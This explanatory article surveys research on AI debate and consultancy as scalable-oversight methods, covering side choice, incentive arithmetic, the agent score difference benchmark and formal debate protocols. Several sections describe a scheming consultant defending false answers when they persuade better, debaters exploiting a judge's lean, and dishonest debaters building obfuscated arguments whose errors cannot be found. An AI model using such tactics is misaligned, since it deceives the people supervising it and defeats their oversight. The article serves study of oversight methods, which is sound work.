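# Do AI debates lead language models to defend the correct answer, and does knowing the answer change the side they choose?

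## What is an AI debate, and what can a debater know?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two language models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which of them is right. Each model earns a reward by convincing the judge. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

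Companies now train language models by having people, or models standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and then making the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the rater can't, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

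### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. There are others they can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Sometimes they can't even judge the finished answer, because its flaw is too subtle to spot without help. The paper proposes a game for this last case. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss.

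In their example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have chosen wrongly by stopping after Alice's objection, but only has to follow the one line of argument on which the two agents still disagree, rather than hear every consideration for and against each place.

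The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope that play will settle into a state where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and they give a formal argument for this with idealised players. They stress that neither agent has to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and neither is assigned to fool the judge.

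### One question, argued twice

Michael and colleagues ran debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. The judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and could either stop the debate or accept a small penalty to continue.

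One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer, A, was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

Debater A first quoted a passage from late in the story in which two Cuban agents, arrested after the discovery of an arms cache, protest that "a fat little Russian" framed them. Debater B relied on Pashkov's statement at the sale that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B and asked A whether the fat little Russian was really Pashkov. A quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat, and objected that B had shown only that a sale took place. B answered with Cold War background. The judge moved to 60% for A but asked how the framing had worked. A answered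 with the deciding detail, that Pashkov had stolen an invoice from the Cubans and dropped it on the seat of a stolen car, where it was later found. At the judge's request, B spent the last turn quoting the sale scene, including the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for A.

The same question was also used in consultancy, the usual comparison with debate, in which a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time. This consultant was assigned B and, over eleven turns, kept returning to the remark about disturbances near the United States. When the judge asked what a defender of A would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrests, called them a tough sell, and left out the invoice in the stolen car. The judge chose B with 60% confidence, suspecting that some evidence was missing.

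Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it doesn't show how often either happens. It does illustrate how debate can help a judge, since the decisive fact came up because a debater had a reason to mention it.

### Who decides which side a debater takes

In both sessions the experimenters decided who defended what. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Assigning sides guarantees a dispute and lets researchers compare the same debater on both answers, but it departs from the principle that nobody has to lie. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their first experiments, where they named one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy,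 and a player trained to play optimally would become honest.

A debater can instead choose which answer to defend. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting even a possibly deceptive AI choose, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this, along with open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and an opponent defends the other. The researchers inferred the model's choice by asking it each question directly, then finding the debater assigned to that answer in debates they had already run. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked the model itself to choose a side, after describing the judge to it.

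In other experiments, a debater commits to a side by writing a solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model, the proposer, solve a mathematics problem without a list of options. A second copy, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The critic had no choice of side, because it received more reward when the judge accepted the solution less often. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used the same roles for programming and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

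### Four things that "knowing the answer" can mean

The debaters in the Pashkov sessions had read the source and their judge had not, which created an information gap. Irving and colleagues used such a gap as a substitute for better reasoning, because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks. In their experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit, declared which digit they would argue for, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar chose them.

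A debater that reads a source may not understand it. The prompts of Khan and colleagues contain the story, the two answers and the one the debater must defend, but don't indicate which answer is correct. Carro and colleagues describe this set-up, among others, as privileged access to the ground-truth answers, which overstates what Khan and colleagues' debaters are given.

When asked directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the main debater of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, correctly answered 88% of questions that came with an article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. Carro and colleagues required more than a single reply before calling an answer a belief. They asked each of four models every question five times and took the most frequent answer, then reworded the question and discarded it if any model's answer changed, which left 145 of 300 questions. These were moral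 dilemmas and matters of opinion with no recorded correct answer, so a model could hold a prior belief about them without there being a correct answer to know.

A debater could be given the true label, or a reward based on it, but normally only the experimenter holds the label. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used labels only for scoring in their main debates. In a comparison run, they rewarded the proposer for matching the reference answer, and in a side experiment they used the labels to train a critic.

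**A debater may be able to work out the answer after training.** The model in that study began slightly below the judge, which solved about 67% of the problems by itself, and overtook it after a little training. In the side experiment, a critic rewarded for sorting correct solutions from incorrect ones learned to do so accurately, which suggests that the model already had the underlying ability. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, so being able to recognize a correct solution is not the same as being able to convince the judge. The debater and judge saw the same problem and were meant to differ in reasoning ability. This capability gap is arguably closer than an information gap to the situation that worries people about very advanced AI, and there is no strong reason to assume that results from one kind of gap carry over to the other.

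In practice, a debater can fit one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a model reads the Pashkov story and takes his remark about disturbances near the United States at face value. It answers B when asked directly, but the experimenter then assigns it A, the correct answer. The experimenter will count it as the debater on the side of truth, although it is defending an answer it rejects and its opponent may be sincere. Carro and colleagues object to earlier experiments on this ground, arguing that lying requires believing that what you say is false, so defending a wrong answer is not enough.

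The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro imply that on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of question, the copy arguing for the correct answer was defending one the model had rejected when asked directly. Human debaters sometimes doubt the official answer too. In surveys after the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters leaned towards thinking it wrong in 3% of cases and rated it evenly disputable in another 10%.

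### What the experiments measure

Four measures come up repeatedly. Judge accuracy is the share of questions for which the judge's final answer is correct. Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Correct-side advantage is how much more often a debater wins when defending the correct answer than when defending a wrong one. Khan and colleagues express this advantage as a difference in Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. When a model writes its own answers, proposer accuracy is the share that are correct.

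A little arithmetic shows how they relate. Follow one debater, and say its answer is correct in a share $p$ of debates. The judge accepts that answer with probability $c$ when it is correct and $w$ when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{win rate} = pc + (1-p)w$$

$$\text{judge accuracy} = pc + (1-p)(1-w)$$

$$\text{correct-side advantage} = c - w$$

and if the debater wrote the answer itself, $p$ is the proposer accuracy.

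When experimenters assign each side half of the time, $p$ is one half and judge accuracy reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-w)$. Accuracy and correct-side advantage then rise and fall together, but win rate need not follow them. A consultant so persuasive that the judge always agrees has a win rate of 100%, while the judge's accuracy is only 50%. Khan and colleagues saw a trend in this direction, with judge accuracy falling as their consultants became more persuasive. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the average win rate is 50% by construction, however accurate the judge is.

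When the debater picks its own side, a judge can be accurate without any correct-side advantage. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Judge accuracy is 82%, but only because the model is usually right, and the correct-side advantage is zero. Judge accuracy can also be high when the proposer is usually wrong. If a proposer is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, judge accuracy is 90%, though most of what the proposer writes is false. For this reason, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report proposer accuracy separately and score the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and correctness, which gives no credit for simply agreeing with a mostly correct model.

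### A training method, mostly studied without training

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. Copies of a model would debate each other repeatedly, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. If false answers lose debates, a model trained this way should stop giving them. After training, a user would ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate, which is why proposer accuracy matters so much for the original purpose.

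Most experiments prompt existing models to play the roles, or use a simpler substitute for training. Khan and colleagues, for instance, generated up to 16 candidate arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that prompting reveals little about how trained debaters would behave. They add that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may handicap the one defending the wrong answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they assigned the answers, so the debaters were rewarded for defending a given answer well, not for picking the right one.

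This leaves open whether an AI that knows the right answer, and has been trained to be as convincing as possible, does best by arguing for the side it believes. Roger raised this question in a comment under the Alignment Forum post of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and thought that answering it would probably require fine-tuning models.

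## When does it pay a debater to choose the true side?

Suppose a debater can choose which of two answers, A or B, to defend, and is rewarded only for winning. A simple, purely illustrative calculation shows when it would choose the answer it believes.

Let $p_T$ and $p_F$ be the chances that the judge accepts the debater's answer when it is true and when it is false, so that the correct-side advantage is $p_T - p_F$. The debater thinks A is true with probability $q$. If it defends A, it has the truth on its side with probability $q$, and if it defends B, with probability $1-q$. So

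$$P(\text{win with A}) = q\,p_T + (1-q)\,p_F$$

$$P(\text{win with B}) = (1-q)\,p_T + q\,p_F$$

and choosing A instead of B changes its chance of winning by

$$(2q-1)(p_T-p_F)$$

The factor $2q-1$ measures how much the debater knows. It is zero if the debater has no idea which answer is true, and one if the debater is certain of A. The factor $p_T-p_F$ depends on the judge, the format and the debater's skill.

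Suppose a debater is 90% sure that A is true ($q = 0.9$), and it wins 70% of the time when defending a true answer ($p_T = 0.7$) and 60% when defending a false one ($p_F = 0.6$). It then wins 69% of the time with A and 61% with B, so it gains eight percentage points by defending the answer it believes. If $p_T$ and $p_F$ are swapped, so that false answers are more persuasive, it gains the same eight points by defending B, which it thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. If it became certain that A was true, its gain from defending B would grow to ten points. Knowing the answer therefore gives a debater more reason to defend the true side only if the judge is easier to convince of true answers, and more reason to defend the wrong side if false answers are more persuasive.

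The true side also has to have the advantage on the question being debated. Suppose it is ten points more persuasive on 80% of questions and ten points less persuasive on the rest. A debater that knows every answer but can't tell which questions are which will win more often on average if it always defends the truth. A debater that knows the judge well enough to tell them apart will do better by arguing for the false answer on the other 20%, so knowing the judge better can make a debater's answers less accurate.

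Win probabilities like 0.7 and 0.6 on the two sides are plausible for a consultant, who has no opponent, or for a debater stronger than its opponent. When two equally able copies of a model defend opposite answers, one wins exactly when the other loses, so the probability of winning on the false side is $p_F = 1 - p_T$, where $p_T$ is the probability of winning on the true side. The true side then has the advantage if it wins more than half of its debates.

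### A judge who leans towards one answer

A judge may favour an answer before hearing any arguments. Suppose the judge leans towards B, which adds $b$ to the debater's chance of winning with B and takes $b$ from its chance with A. The gain from choosing A becomes

$$(2q-1)(p_T-p_F) - 2b$$

With the original numbers, the choice reverses if the judge leans toward B by more than four points. At five points, the debater wins 64% of the time with A and 66% with B, so it should defend B even though it is 90% sure that A is correct. Such a small lean is enough because the correct side has only a small advantage. Carro and colleagues found that models tend to favour positions aligned with the judge's.

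Strong enough evidence should overcome the judge's lean, so treating the lean as a fixed number of points is crude. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses debates in which every argument is an independent piece of evidence. Each argument multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, so the starting odds matter less as evidence accumulates. If a judge starts at four to one in favour of B, a debater defending A needs arguments that outweigh its opponent's by more than four to one to win. A debater that knows A is true but doesn't have that much evidence would do better to defend B.

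### Why the true side may be harder to argue

The true side can be at a disadvantage even if nobody can lie. In Kovařík and Carey's general model, both debaters know all the facts, choose their answers simultaneously and then argue. Skilled debaters can foresee how each argument would go, so they choose the answer that will do best. Kovařík and Carey therefore rate a debate format by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

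In a simple version of debate, each turn truthfully reveals one fact, and a debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate. Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do. The judge initially gives each condition an even chance, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater confirms five conditions while its opponent brings up irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other five, so the judge estimates the chance that all ten hold at 1 in 32, or about 3%. A debater therefore does best by answering "3%", even if it knows that all ten hold.

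Kovařík and Carey call this an unfair question because one side needs ten facts to prove its case and the other needs none. They prove that the problem disappears if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact by itself. The problem also depends on a naive judge, who ignores why a debater might leave something out. An opponent who knew of a single failed condition could win at once by revealing it, so a shrewder judge would take the opponent's silence as evidence that no condition had failed.

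A judge can also try to help the true side by choosing a good rule for deciding who wins. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages went with higher or lower productivity. The politician believes that 32 of 40 increases support one answer and eight support the other, but doesn't know which answer has the 32. Two economists with opposing views know every case, and each must submit four that support their own side. Both can do this easily, so the politician learns nothing from seeing four examples on each side. If the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit, even though the spelling is irrelevant to wages.

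More generally, the politician could rank all possible sets of four cases at random and declare that the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, but 70 ways to choose four from eight, so the economist with fewer cases would win about once in 500 times. This works because the politician can check every case and the side that ought to win has many more of them. The true side doesn't have that advantage on the question about the ten conditions.

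### Letting an untrusted consultant choose

Roger's *Open consultancy* applies similar reasoning to a lone AI consultant that may be scheming, meaning secretly working against its supervisors. During training, the AI's reward is the judge's estimate of how likely its side is to be correct. Regular consultancy assigns that side at random, whereas open consultancy lets the AI pick it. After training, users ask the AI which side it would pick and take that as the answer, without consulting the judge.

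Roger argues that if true answers are easier to argue for, this training will force even a scheming model to argue for them. On any given question, this requires that the AI's best case for the correct answer be more convincing than its best case for the incorrect one, and that the AI know how convincing each would be. For a consultant that knows the answer, this means $p_T > p_F$.

Suppose again that $p_T = 0.7$ and $p_F = 0.6$. With randomly assigned consultants, the judge is right 70% of the time when the consultant defends the truth and 40% of the time when it doesn't, or 55% overall. A consultant that knows the answer and can choose always picks the true side, because that gives it a 70% chance of convincing the judge instead of 60%. A judge who is right only 55% of the time can therefore be enough to train a consultant that is always right. Users get that accuracy only if they take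 the consultant's choice as final. If the judge still made the final decision, accuracy would be 70%.

Three toy models describe situations in which Roger thinks open consultancy could even beat debate:

- **The judge is noisy.** Correct answers are slightly more convincing on average, but there is a lot of random variation that the AI can't predict. If the average advantage is small enough compared with the variation, a debate between assigned sides is nearly a coin flip. A consultant can't foresee the random part, so it always goes with the side that is more convincing on average, which is the true one.
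- **The judge has an unknown weakness.** The AI must support its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish and very few of the quotations are in Spanish. Debate does little better than chance. A consultant that doesn't know about this limitation should always defend the truth, in case this is one of the texts the judge can follow.
- **The AI needs to think before it knows the answer.** Suppose that settling a mathematical claim takes a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half of the time the result would support its opponent. An open consultant does best by calculating first and choosing afterwards.

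In the examples of the noisy judge and the Spanish-speaking judge, not knowing the judge too well can keep a consultant honest. The noisy-judge model also assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without the opposing argument beside it, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

Training can also remove the consultant's incentive to choose the true side if the judge becomes too trusting. A judge who notices that the consultant usually picks the right side might start to believe whatever it argues, and every answer would then earn the maximum reward. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if the side were assigned at random. This wouldn't help against an AI so persuasive that it can argue equally well for correct and incorrect answers. It also wouldn't help if the AI deliberately avoided trying good arguments for some answers, because training can only reinforce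 arguments that the AI has tried. Roger says debate shares both weaknesses.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both regular consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, if the AI was trained with reinforcement learning. Roger reasoned in part that models at the time were probably bad at predicting when a wrong answer would be easier to defend, so they would do best by being honest on most questions. More capable models may be better at making such predictions, which would weaken the argument.

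### Does a lone consultant find the truth easier to argue?

Akbir Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, objected in a comment under Roger's post that there is no reason to assume true answers are more convincing in consultancy, where only one side speaks and a non-expert struggles to tell truth from lies. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge would see both and could choose only one, so an argument's persuasiveness depends on the format and the opponent.

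Khan added that if falsehoods are more convincing, a consultant assigned a random side is better than one that can choose, because a scheming consultant would take every opportunity to mislead. The example above shows this if we swap the numbers so that $p_T = 0.6$ and $p_F = 0.7$. With random sides, the judge is right 45% of the time. A fully informed consultant that is free to choose always defends the false answer, so anyone who trusts its choice is always wrong.

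In reply, Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very smart AIs, largely because interactions between arguments are often important. When this starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. Roger also accepted that the post may have overstated the case for open over regular consultancy, but maintained that supervisors should be able to identify the kinds of question on which the judge has no useful signal. This seems optimistic, because people want help from an AI on questions they can't answer themselves, and on many of those they may not know how far to trust their own judgment either.

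Julian Michael, commenting as julianjm, argued that everything about open consultancy applies equally to debate. He said that in proper debate training, the reward for winning should also influence which answer the model first gives. The model would learn to propose the answer it expects to be most convincing, then debate it against the answer next most likely to win. Roger hadn't considered this and agreed that debate would then have the same benefits.

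Michael also explained that he and his colleagues assigned sides at random in their experiments so that a judge couldn't score well just by trusting a consultant that is usually right. They never meant random assignment as a way to get answers in practice.

Together, the two commenters' points imply that if the reward for winning shapes the choice of answer in both methods, debate has an edge only if an opponent widens the gap between $p_T$ and $p_F$ by damaging false cases more than true ones. After the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked Michael (2024) whether rewarding debaters for winning would encourage manipulation, and he answered that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point it out. In the talk, he also mentioned the unsolved training problem of how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. The calculation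 at the start of this section doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that one of the two sides is true.

### Measuring the incentive directly

Judge accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method rewards honesty, according to Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They propose the agent score difference, or ASD, which compares how well the same AI would do by arguing for the true answer and for the false one:

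$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. They correspond to $p_T$ and $p_F$, but they are the judge's stated probabilities rather than chances of winning. Because they come from two separate conversations, they needn't add up to one. If $p_\top$ is 0.8 and $p_\bot$ is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive score means the AI does better by arguing for the true answer.

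They argue against using judge accuracy as a measure by describing a method they call OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, and every time if they told it which answer was correct. OpenTrust would therefore score well on judge accuracy, but its ASD is zero.

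In their view, comparing debate with regular consultancy doesn't solve the problem. A debate judge always hears both sides, while half the time a consultancy judge hears only the wrong one, so it's unsurprising that debate leads to better verdicts. The ASD doesn't depend on how often consultants lie. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the ASD carries the same information as the judge's score, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater one follows.

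Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the debaters and consultants were stronger models, some with a calculator. These results use a different scoring formula, equal to twice the difference between $p_\top$ and $p_\bot$, so scores can range from −2 to 2.

| What the judge hears | Average ASD |
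|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI scores by agreeing with the judge's own view | 1.24 |
| A single argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| A consultant who also answers the judge's questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, and the number of turns made no significant difference. But an AI rewarded only for agreeing with the judge would have had nearly 90% as much incentive to be truthful as it had in debate, because the judge could solve many of the problems alone. The experiment is therefore a weak test of debate, which is intended for questions the judge can't answer alone. The low scores for consultancy suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, although the consultants' different prompt may also have contributed.

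A positive ASD doesn't guarantee that a model will be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest modelling the chance that it argues for the true answer as

$$\frac{e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}}$$

where a low $\beta$ means that the model responds strongly to small differences in reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the chance is 57% if $\beta$ is 1 and about 95% if $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that pursues reward more single-mindedly is therefore more truthful when the ASD is positive, and less truthful when it is negative.

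The experiment couldn't test this prediction because the researchers told the models which answers to defend. They measured the reward for honesty, but not whether a model would respond to it. They recommend that future work look at the worst scores as well as the average, since a capable AI might need only a few successful deceptions to do serious harm.

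## What if a debater knows the answer but cannot show it to the judge?

The previous section took the persuasiveness of true and false answers as given. In separate mathematical work, researchers try to design debate rules that guarantee the true side an advantage. What they can prove depends on how much a debater can demonstrate step by step, which may be much less than the debater knows.

### What the 2018 result assumes

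Irving and colleagues based their formal argument on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge can only do calculations that finish in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If an untrusted expert supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. If two debaters play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems with easily checked solutions.

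A board game shows why a second debater helps so much. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within fifty moves. Nobody could show the judge every possible continuation, but two debaters can play the game out. If White can force a win and plays perfectly, White wins, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so a debater who is right always finds the move that proves it. A real player may know that White is winning and still choose the wrong move. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add that using debate for safety requires two models with equal abilities, proper incentives to debate, and at least one model that tells the truth.

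### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the 2018 proposal with human debaters and judges. They identified the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain the factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but has to guess which to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides the disputed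 range into ten more. It would take about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge could check by division, and an honest debater who guessed every time would find the factor in about one in $10^{300}$ debates.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that errors in a primality test are much easier to find than factors. They were more worried by their physics debates about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. On every question they studied, a dishonest debater could construct an argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if its answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the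 wrong answer. Honest arguments could be just as long. Two of them already had around 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

Obfuscation makes false answers win nearly as often as true ones, so in the earlier calculation about choosing sides, even a debater that is certain of the right answer gains almost nothing by defending it.

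The problem is particularly hard to avoid when knowledge comes from experience. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The same may be true of a model that has learned a reliable pattern from data. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify.

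### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. They prove that, under their rules, an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed, however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafts a legal contract, a human rater would read a few sentences rather than the whole document.

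This works because the debaters have to write out all their reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can go through every step, and the person only needs to check a step the opponent disputes. In the prime number example, a dishonest debater could no longer just assert that a huge range contains no factor. It would have to show the divisions, and there are far too many to write out.

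The same rule excludes many honest arguments. A model may reach an answer through a short calculation that only another AI could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version of the calculation that a person could judge may be far too long for the model to produce. If so, the debater can't show the judge that it is right.

### Estimating where the error might be

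Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters skip most of the argument again, but gave the opponent an easier job. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the error. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate goes like this:

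1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one that a person can judge.

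The prover earns a small reward at the start if the estimator's probability favours its answer. After that, it earns more by correctly predicting the direction of errors and inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. It has then rejected the whole argument without knowing where the error is. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't point to a probability that is badly wrong. If it picks a claim at random, that claim is probably true, and the estimator's 90% is only ten points too low. If the prover splits that claim in the same way again, the estimator will be off by only about one point.

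Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose a proof has ten steps, all of them true, and the conclusion needs every one. The estimator can give each step a 90% probability while insisting that the proof fails, and the prover can gain only a little by correcting any single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

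$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. For the ten-step proof, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% risk at each step can add up to certain failure. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

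If a prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, it can expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. For any prover, some estimator can limit its average reward to roughly this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time would then earn about 80% as much as one that is always right. Being able to answer every subclaim is a much stricter test of knowledge than getting the original answer right.

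A prover whose only arguments are unstable loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same form. They suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single wrong step matters. Debaters could then use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

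The proof doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. It relies on a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and it shows only that the estimator would be fairly small compared with the prover. Even that depends on having few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten. The original theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which a 2026 revision corrected.

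### Rules that work against every opponent

The estimator in this proof has to suit the prover it faces. Game theorists describe such situations with the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. Here the prover leads, and honesty is its best choice only if the estimator has found a good reply to each way the prover might cheat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

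A dominant strategy is stronger because it is the best choice whatever the other player does. A tax inspector who must work out how each firm cheats is like the follower in a Stackelberg game. Random audits with heavy enough fines could make honesty every firm's best choice, without anyone having to work that out.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy with rules that resemble a random audit. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of her argument, and they debate that subclaim, continuing until a person can judge what is left.

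Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and puts the number at 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of these at random. If she says that only 50 support it, Bob can win by objecting that a single mistake would overturn her conclusion.

If $\rho$ is 4 at every level and the debate goes three levels deep, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each debate. Three hundred repetitions would catch it with more than 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would instead take almost a million checks. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, or even the correct answer to the original question. This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator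 debate holds only on average over many questions.

Alice is sure to win honestly only if she has an argument that isn't too sensitive and can answer every subclaim in it. If her only argument for the true answer is too sensitive, she loses immediately by using it. In a single three-level debate, she might win up to 63 times in 64 by defending the false answer with an argument that looks less sensitive. If the debate were repeated enough times, she would almost always lose either way, so she would no longer be tempted to defend the false answer.

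Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do substantially better for the same kind of argument if debaters and judges can only ask people for judgements and can't inspect how people reach them. Delicate arguments will therefore probably remain a problem unless someone finds a way around that restriction.

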